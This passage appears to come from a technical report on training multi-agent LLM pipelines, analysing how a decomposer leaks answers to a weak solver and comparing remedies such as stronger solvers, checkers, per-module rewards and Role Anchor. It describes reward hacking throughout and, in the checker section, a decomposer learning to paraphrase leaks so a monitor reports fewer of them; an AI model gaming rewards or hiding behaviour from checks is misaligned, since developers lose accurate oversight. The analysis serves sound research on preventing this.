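A repair experiment better shows the method's practical value. Ma and colleagues took 50 failed runs, had GPT-4o revise each one according to the method's diagnosis, and restarted the task from the repaired step. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% with a random one. But they didn't test repairs based on GPT-4o's own diagnosis from the log, so it isn't clear how much their method added.

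Tracing a failure upstream can mislead a developer whose decomposer leaks answers. The log will usually show that the decomposer wrote a wrong answer and the solver copied it, so the decomposer caused that failure. But if the decomposer learned to answer questions because the solver was too weak during training, the solver's weakness is the original cause, and a developer can't see that in a log of the finished pipeline.

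### Why prompts might not interact when models do

The swap grid is most useful when the value of one module depends on another. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no sign of this dependence between prompts. They built two-agent pipelines, wrote ten prompts for each agent and tested all 100 combinations on 30 questions. They did this for three tasks (answering questions, writing code and summarizing articles) and with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon Nova Lite.

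They then used analysis of variance to split the variation in scores into parts due to the questions, each agent's prompt, the interaction between the prompts, and noise. The interaction accounted for 0.18% to 2.15% of the variation and was never statistically significant. Choosing the best prompt for each agent separately always came within 3.3 points of the best combination.

Even the largest of these interactions, which accounted for 2.15% of the variation in Haiku's coding scores, is about the size that noise alone would produce. The prompts in such a grid can interact in 81 independent ways, and given the noise in those scores, chance should account for about 2.2% of the variation.

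This seems to conflict with the 19-point interaction between the Gemini models, but the two results are compatible. Suppose a pipeline succeeds only if both modules do, and each succeeds 80% of the time. If a better prompt raises each module to 82%, the interaction is

0.82² − 2 × (0.82 × 0.80) + 0.80² = 0.0004,

which no ordinary test would detect. If a stronger model raises each module from 40% to 90%, the interaction is

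0.9² − 2 × (0.9 × 0.4) + 0.4² = 0.25.

The pipeline works the same way in both cases. The interaction between the two improvements is their product, so it almost disappears when both are small. In the experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, each agent's choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation.

*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) likewise suggests that models matter more than prompts. It reports that choosing a different model for each module improved results more than specialised prompt optimization did, and can change a system's performance by up to 100%. Such a large gain doesn't prove that the modules interact, since it could be the sum of several independent gains.

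Training weights on the final answer could also create dependencies that the prompt experiment wouldn't detect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompts didn't interact because modern models respond to a message's content and largely ignore its style. Leakage does change the content, since a decomposer that writes "Nepal" removes a step from the solver's work.

Training also differs from trying ten prompts. The prompts varied in strategy, tone and structure, but no reward shaped them to suit the other agent. Reinforcement learning makes thousands of small changes and reinforces whatever works with the current partner. The experiment also didn't pair a strong model with a weak one, because each of these pipelines used one model for both agents.

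In the prompt study, which agent's prompt mattered depended on the model. On the question-answering task, the second agent's prompt had a significant effect with Haiku, but neither agent's prompt did with Nova Lite. On summaries, the first agent's prompt mattered with Nova Lite but not with Haiku. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test, which they price at about $80, after every change of model. They also think prompts may interact in pipelines with feedback loops, shared memory or more than two agents, none of which they tested.

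## What can be changed, and what does each change cost?

A decomposer gains by leaking when a × c is greater than g × qⁿ, so a developer can remove the incentive by changing any of these quantities. The table shows the effect of each change made on its own to the earlier example, in which the solver gets each of two steps right half the time.

| Change | Reward for honest decomposition | Reward for leaking |
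|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| The solver's accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| The decomposer can find only 20% of the answers instead of 60% | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| A checker catches 70% of leaks and cancels their reward | 0.23 | 0.17 |

All three changes give honest decomposition a higher reward than leaking, but only the stronger solver also makes the pipeline more accurate. With either of the other two changes, an honest pipeline is right 23% of the time, less than half as often as the leaking one. A developer who wants the modules to keep their assigned roles and the pipeline to be accurate has to improve the weak module at some point.

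### Strengthen the weak module

With two sub-questions, leaking is advantageous until the solver is right about 80% of the time. A solver that starts at 50% has to cut its errors by 60% to reach that threshold. With four sub-questions, the threshold is 89%, and the same solver has to cut its errors by nearly 80%.

It's safer to aim well above the threshold for two reasons. The threshold can rise during training, and even if the solver is good enough that complete leaks bring no benefit, the decomposer may still take over single steps.

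A stronger solver can cost more than splitting the work between models was meant to save. Suppose a call to the large decomposer costs 10 units and a call to the small solver costs 1, so a question with two sub-questions costs 12. With a solver that has an accuracy of 0.85 and costs 4 units a call, the question costs 18. The large model alone would cost 10 and be right 60% of the time, so the developer pays 80% more for a gain of five percentage points. These prices are made up, but the comparison is worth making before any joint training.

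Training the existing solver first doesn't increase the compute needed to answer each question later, but it requires sub-questions with known answers. MuSiQue supplies answers to the intermediate steps, but a company working with its own documents would have to write them. The training set should include some sub-questions from the untrained decomposer, because a solver trained only on carefully written ones may fail on those the decomposer produces.

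Guu and colleagues' retriever and Glasmachers' robot both learned properly after separate training of this kind. But neither system's weak module was a small language model, and a half-billion-parameter solver may stop improving before it reaches the threshold. The developer can easily check this by measuring q on held-out sub-questions before joint training starts.

### Limit what a module can see or send

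A decomposer that never sees the passages can leak only what it remembers. Cao and colleagues' test without passages suggests how little that may be, since their leaking pipeline then got only 5% of questions right. If the decomposer could find 5% of the answers from memory, the break-even accuracy for two steps would fall from 0.80 to

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 0.9) = 0.23.

Honest decomposition would then be worthwhile even if the solver failed on most sub-questions. But the test removed the passages from both modules, so it doesn't measure how well the pipeline would work if the decomposer alone lost them.

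Removing the passages from the decomposer's input could lower accuracy considerably, because they also help it ask good questions. In the example about the county where Imperial is located, the decomposer's first sub-question was "Where is Imperial, Texas located?", although the original question doesn't mention Texas. Without the passages, the decomposer might not know which Imperial the question is about, and a small solver would have to work it out. If the share of good decompositions fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the honest pipeline's accuracy with the weak solver would fall from 23% to 18%.

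The same approach works for a captioner. If it isn't given the question, it can't answer it, but it has to describe everything in the picture because the question could be about any part of it.

Restricting the format of sub-questions is less drastic. A program could reject any sub-question that contains a name missing from the original question, and require "#1" wherever a sub-question depends on the first answer. This would stop "What is the population of Nepal?", but it would also reject "Where is Imperial, Texas located?", where the extra word helps. If both modules are being trained, they may still develop a code that fits the format, as the networks in selective rationalization can.

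When a reader ignores its passages, the developer can't withhold what the reader has memorized, but can train it on passages with changed facts so that answers from memory are wrong on those questions. Preparing and checking these passages takes extra work, and the reader loses some accuracy where its memory was right and the retriever was wrong.

### Penalize leaked answers, or reward refusals

Suppose a checker reads every message during training and sets the reward to zero when it finds an answer. If it catches a share d of leaks, leaking earns 0.57 × (1 − d) in the example. Honest decomposition earns 0.225, so the checker has to catch more than

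1 − 0.225/0.57 = 61%

of leaks, or slightly more if it also flags some honest messages.

A text search should catch most leaks at the start of training, because most of them simply name the answer. But the decomposer might later learn to describe the answer instead, and the checker might catch only a tenth of such descriptions. A weak solver would misread some of them, but even if it decoded only 60%, a paraphrased leak would earn 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.32, still more than honest decomposition. The penalty would then have taught the decomposer to hide its leaks, and the checker would report fewer of them even though the leaking continued.

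A language model can catch more paraphrases than a text search, and Miao and colleagues used one to check captions. This check adds a model call for every message, and the model can make mistakes. The developer should measure the result with a different test, whichever checker was used in training. One such test is to give the solver the sub-questions without the passages.

A related risk is that a checker and a trained model from the same family can drift together until the checker's score means little. Zhang (2026) describes this in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how developers train teams of language models. The survey also found that developers set the weights of combined rewards by hand, so each extra penalty adds another weight to tune.

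An easier fix for the reader may be to stop counting a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a refusal earns a reward s, and the reader is right 65% of the time from memory and 90% of the time with a good passage. If s is between 0.65 and 0.9, the reader does best by following good passages and refusing otherwise, provided it can tell good passages from bad ones. A lower s still rewards answering from memory more than refusing, and a higher s trains the reader to refuse everything. The drawback is that the pipeline gives no answer to some questions the reader would have got right from memory.

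### Train one module at a time

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the AI company Moonshot, describes how the company trained an orchestrator that splits a task into subtasks, starts subagents to work on them in parallel, and learns from the result. The subagents are copies of the Kimi K2.5 model from an earlier point in its training, and Moonshot froze them to simplify credit assignment.

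The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The last term scores the final result, and each of the other two addresses a specific failure. The first failure is that the orchestrator does everything itself, which the developers call serial collapse, so r_parallel rewards it for starting subagents. But that reward can lead to spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The term r_finish therefore rewards subtasks the subagents complete. The developers gradually reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that only the final result counts by the end.

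They also limit the time a run may take, measured in critical steps. Each stage counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent).

If the orchestrator takes one step and then three subagents take 4, 5 and 12 steps, the stage counts as 13 steps. Adding a fourth subagent that takes 2 steps doesn't change the count, but splitting the longest job between two subagents that take 6 steps each lowers it to 7. So the orchestrator can fit more work into the limit only by dividing it well.

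Serial collapse resembles a decomposer taking over its solver's work, but the two extra reward terms wouldn't stop answer leakage. A subtask that already contains its answer still starts a subagent and is the easiest kind to finish, so both terms would reward it. Once their weights reach zero, the reward again depends only on the final result. If the frozen subagents are too weak for their share of the work, the orchestrator still gains by doing that share itself.

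Moonshot could have strengthened that incentive by training the orchestrator with small subagents first, to save computing time, and switching to larger ones later. The subagents were therefore weakest early in training, when the orchestrator was forming its habits. The report shows accuracy and parallelism rising together during training, so the orchestrator evidently didn't end up working alone. But the report doesn't measure how much of the solution the subtasks already contained. Zhang's survey adds that Moonshot hasn't disclosed how quickly it reduced the two weights, or enough other detail for anyone to reproduce the training.

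Another option is to train the planning role first and the whole pipeline afterwards. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebAnchor*, did this with a model that searches the web. The same model writes a plan and then carries it out:

1. In the first stage, the model writes only the opening plan. A language model scores it from 0 to 5 on six criteria, including whether it covers every condition in the question and whether someone could follow it. Training updates only the plan.
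2. In the second stage, the model carries out the whole search and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter version on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. The coverage score measures how fully the plan covers the question, and the alignment score measures how well the plan keeps to the goal.

| Training | Accuracy | Coverage | Alignment | Tool calls per question |
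|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 44.0% | 36.0 | 61.2 | 15.5 |
| Plan only | 42.0% | 48.2 | 67.2 | 14.9 |
| Plan first, then final answer | 46.0% | 50.2 | 67.0 | 17.3 |

Plan quality held up when training switched to the final answer, so the first stage had a lasting effect. The accuracy gain is small and came with about 12% more tool calls. Its size is slightly uncertain because the accuracy for training on the final answer alone is 42.0% in the paper's text but 44.0% in its tables. With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 11.6%.

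Yu, Zhang and colleagues used one model for both roles, so their system had no weak partner. The planner also works before any search, so it has no documents to take an answer from. The result is encouraging for a developer who wants to teach a decomposer its role before joint training, but it doesn't show that the decomposer would keep to that role when paired with a solver that fails half the time. The method also needs a scoring guide for plans, which the researchers refined using human judgements.

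### Reward each module for what it contributes

A more precise reward could tell a module whether its own output helped. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, built a method called TraceLift around this idea. A planner writes out its reasoning, and a frozen executor uses it to produce an answer or a program. The executor also attempts the problem without the plan. The difference in its success rate is the plan's uplift:

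u = (success rate with the plan) − (success rate without it).

The planner's reward is

R = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × Q × u,

where V is 1 if the executor's result is correct and 0 otherwise, and Q is a quality score between 0 and 1. A separate model gives this score after reading the problem and the plan. In the main experiments, the executor made three attempts to estimate each success rate.

The next table compares TraceLift with training on the executor's result alone. Each figure is an average over four benchmarks and three runs.

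| Model | Code, result only | Code, TraceLift | Maths, result only | Maths, TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 54.9% | 64.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.5% | 34.5% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

The uplift seems to matter. When Han and colleagues removed it and rewarded only quality, Qwen2.5-7B's average on code fell to 51.6%, lower than when it was trained on the result alone. But estimating the uplift more precisely didn't help. Using five attempts gave 53.2%, and using one gave 53.8%.

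A leaked answer would also count as uplift. Suppose the executor solves a problem a third of the time by itself. These numbers are made up:

| Plan | Executor's success with the plan | Quality score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 2/3 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Correct answer without reasoning | 1 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Wrong answer without reasoning | 0 | 0.3 | −0.05 |

The planner gets more reward for stating the answer than for writing the sound plan if its answer is right more than 82% of the time. If the reward depended only on the final result, the threshold would be 67%. The quality score therefore weakens the incentive to leak the answer but can't eliminate it, because half of the reward doesn't depend on quality. If the planner writes a full solution and the quality model scores it 0.9, the threshold falls back to 67%.

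The quality model is more likely to penalise a leak in code than in maths. For code, one of the five criteria behind its training data is whether the reasoning avoids giving away the finished program. The maths criteria include nothing similar, although Han and colleagues removed final answers from the good examples. Oddly, the formula also lowers the reward for a harmful plan as its quality score rises, so a careful plan that misleads the executor gets a lower reward than a bare wrong answer.

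Han and colleagues didn't count leaked answers, but they did test each trained planner alone on the maths problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, the planner scored 70.2% alone and 69.2% with the executor, and the difference was within a point for the other two models. The executor added almost nothing in maths. This suggests that the planner did most of the problem-solving, but it doesn't prove leakage, since the planner is supposed to reason through the problem. The method also needs three executor runs for every plan, plus three without a plan.

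Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, train a separate reward model for each module. They take two possible outputs from a module, run the rest of the pipeline from each, and record which leads to the better final score on average. The module's reward model learns to rank the outputs in that order, by minimising

−log σ(r₊ − r₋),

where r₊ is its score for the better output, r₋ is its score for the worse one, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Each module can then learn from its own reward model without running the whole pipeline every time. The researchers keep a change only if it improves the final score on a small validation set, and they update the reward models as the pipeline changes.

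Across five systems, these reward models ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78.0% of the time, while GPT-4o with 20 examples did no better than chance. The paper reports that OPTIMAS improved results by an average of 11.92% over the best alternative, but on two systems it compares OPTIMAS with a weaker one. Using the best alternative for every system, the paper's results table gives an average improvement of about 10.6%. OPTIMAS needed about 710 runs of the whole system on average, slightly fewer than two prompt-tuning methods needed.

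Using a reward model addresses a different problem from leakage. If "What is the population of Nepal?" leads to more correct answers than "What is the population of #1?", the reward model will learn to prefer the version that names Nepal. In one system, the reward model came to favour short answers because they scored better on the final metric. Cao and colleagues make the general point that such methods let a module change its job if that improves the final score.

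Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to judging the work itself in *From Delegation to Coordination*. Their system, LEAD-RL, has a main agent that sends research tasks to subagents and combines their reports. Both roles share the same weights and train together. The researchers argue that freezing the subagents, as Moonshot did, stops the two roles from adapting to each other.

A judge labels each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. It sees the correct answer, the task and the evidence the subagent found, but not whether the team succeeded. The label then limits how the team's advantage A affects the subagent:

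| Report | Advantage the subagent receives, before scaling |
|---|---|
| Helpful | A if positive, otherwise 0 |
| Neutral | A |
| Harmful | A if negative, otherwise 0 |

In run 2 of the Mount Everest example, the solver found the right country but the wrong population, and both answers got an advantage of −0.5. With these rules, the first answer would get 0 and only the second would get a negative advantage. A weak module could therefore keep doing what it does well while it learns the rest. The judge treats uncertain verdicts as neutral, which limits the damage from its mistakes but leaves more of the original credit problem unsolved.

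On BrowseComp, this raised accuracy by 2.49 percentage points over joint training in which every agent received the team's advantage. The number of critical steps fell by 24.5%, although the reward had no term for speed.

The judge would catch only the subagent's part in a leak. If the main agent put the answer in the task and a subagent copied it without searching, the report would lack evidence, so the subagent shouldn't get a helpful label. But the main agent would still benefit from leaking, because it always receives the full team advantage and its tasks aren't labeled. To catch this, a developer would have to judge the tasks as well as the reports, which would take at least one more call to the judge each time.

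### Hold a module to its role

Role Anchor, the constraint that Cao and colleagues tested, compares the module's predictions under its role prompt with those under a neutral prompt that omits most of the role instructions. The difference shows what the role prompt contributes, which training is supposed to preserve. This method doesn't need a judge or a definition of leakage.

For a possible next token v, that contribution is the log-ratio

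u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt).

It is positive if the role prompt makes the token more likely. Suppose the decomposer has written "What is the population of" and there are only three possible continuations. Before training, the made-up probabilities are:

| | "#1" | "Nepal" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the role prompt | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| With the neutral prompt | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
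| Log-ratio u | 0.69 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Centred log-ratio | 0.92 | −1.16 | 0.23 |

The role prompt doubles the probability of "#1" and divides that of "Nepal" by four. The last row subtracts the average of the three log-ratios, which is −0.23. After training, the method calculates the centred log-ratios again and penalizes the average squared difference from the old ones:

L = average of (new centred log-ratio − old centred log-ratio)².

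The module's objective becomes the final reward minus λ × L, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments, the average covered the five most likely tokens at each position.

Suppose the trained decomposer gives "#1", "Nepal" and "the" probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 under both prompts. The role prompt no longer has any effect, so every new log-ratio is 0, and the penalty is (0.92² + 1.16² + 0.23²)/3 = 0.75.

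Centring matters when the module improves without changing its role. Suppose the neutral probabilities become 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the role prompt still doubles the first and quarters the second. The results are 1.20, 0.05 and 0.20, which add up to 1.45, so the model divides each by 1.45 to get probabilities. That lowers every log-ratio by log 1.45 = 0.37. The role prompt has the same relative effect as before, so the penalty with centring is 0, but without centring it would be 0.37² = 0.14.

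The same property leaves a loophole, because the method preserves how much the role prompt discourages leaking but doesn't limit how much leaking occurs. Suppose training pushes the neutral probabilities to 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. If the role prompt still doubles the first and quarters the second before all three are rescaled to sum to 1, the probabilities under the role prompt become 0.12, 0.65 and 0.23. The decomposer then writes "Nepal" 65% of the time, and the penalty is still 0.

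Cao and colleagues' decomposer didn't exploit this, at least not by naming answers, since the share of sub-questions containing a gold entity stayed at 14%. But the unchanged share also shows that the method preserves whatever behavior the decomposer started with, including leaks the role prompt failed to prevent.

Of the penalty strengths tried in the retrieval pipeline, the weakest, λ = 0.02, worked best. It raised accuracy with swapped passages from 0.75 to 0.90 and ordinary accuracy from 0.34 to 0.41. Stronger penalties lowered ordinary accuracy without making the reader follow the passages much more. But measured against the 0.447 from the main comparison, even the weakest penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.04.

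In the decomposer pipeline, leakage fell almost steadily as the penalty strength λ rose from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell between λ = 0.10 and λ = 0.50, then partly recovered to 0.35 at λ = 1. Cao and colleagues suggest that a strong enough penalty forces the decomposer to learn a legitimate strategy. But accuracy at λ = 1 was only 0.297 in the main comparison, so the recovery may be chance. A developer would have to test several strengths on each new pipeline, because 0.02 was enough in one and the main result for the other needed 1.00.

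The method adds a modest amount of training time, about 22% for the retrieval pipeline and 18% for the decomposer pipeline, because it runs each text through a frozen copy of the original model under both prompts. The loss of accuracy is the bigger drawback when the partner module is weak, as with the constrained decomposer, which still had to rely on the half-billion-parameter solver.

Role Anchor also requires trainable weights and token probabilities, so it can't keep a term-matching retriever in its role. It doesn't work when the developer is tuning the role prompt either, because the method uses that prompt as its reference.

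### When you can't change the weights

Many developers use models through an API, which returns text but gives no access to the weights. They can still check each message before passing it on. LEAD-RL checks messages while it runs, as well as judging reports during training. A local verifier, which is the same model with different instructions, checks whether a subagent's report covers its task and has evidence for its claims. If the report fails either check, the subagent gets feedback and tries again. A second verifier checks the final answer.

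For a decomposer, the check could flag any sub-question that states something the solver is supposed to find out, and the decomposer would then rewrite it. Suppose 60% of its outputs name an answer and fail the check, 5% paraphrase one in a way the check misses, and 35% leak nothing. If attempts are independent, the decomposer needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average to pass, each followed by a check. About one in eight of the outputs that pass (5 out of 40) still leaks an answer.

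The checks don't change the decomposer's weights, so it can't learn to evade them as it might in training. That protection disappears if the developer tunes the decomposer's prompt on the final score, because the tuning will favor any wording that gets leaks past the checker. The solver still has to answer the sub-questions that pass, so a weak solver will make the pipeline less accurate than it was with the leaks.

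### Matching the remedy to the problem

A developer can skip all of these remedies if the strong module works well enough alone.

| Situation | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The solver fails on good sub-questions, and a better model is affordable | Replace it with one well above the break-even accuracy | A higher price for every question |
| The solver fails but can still learn | Train it separately before joint training | Sub-questions with known answers |
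| The decomposer takes answers from the passages | Withhold the passages from it | Worse sub-questions, and lower accuracy while the solver is weak |
| Leaks follow an obvious pattern | Restrict the format or penalize them | Some useful messages fail the check, and paraphrased leaks may spread |
| The reader answers without evidence | Reward refusals, or train on changed passages | Fewer answers, and some correct memories go unused |
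| It isn't clear which module deserves the credit | Freeze the others, or judge each contribution | Frozen modules can't improve, and judges add calls |
| A module gradually stops following its role prompt | Role Anchor, starting with a low strength | About 20% more training time, and possibly much lower accuracy |
| The models are available only through an API | Check each message and ask for a rewrite | Extra calls and slower answers |
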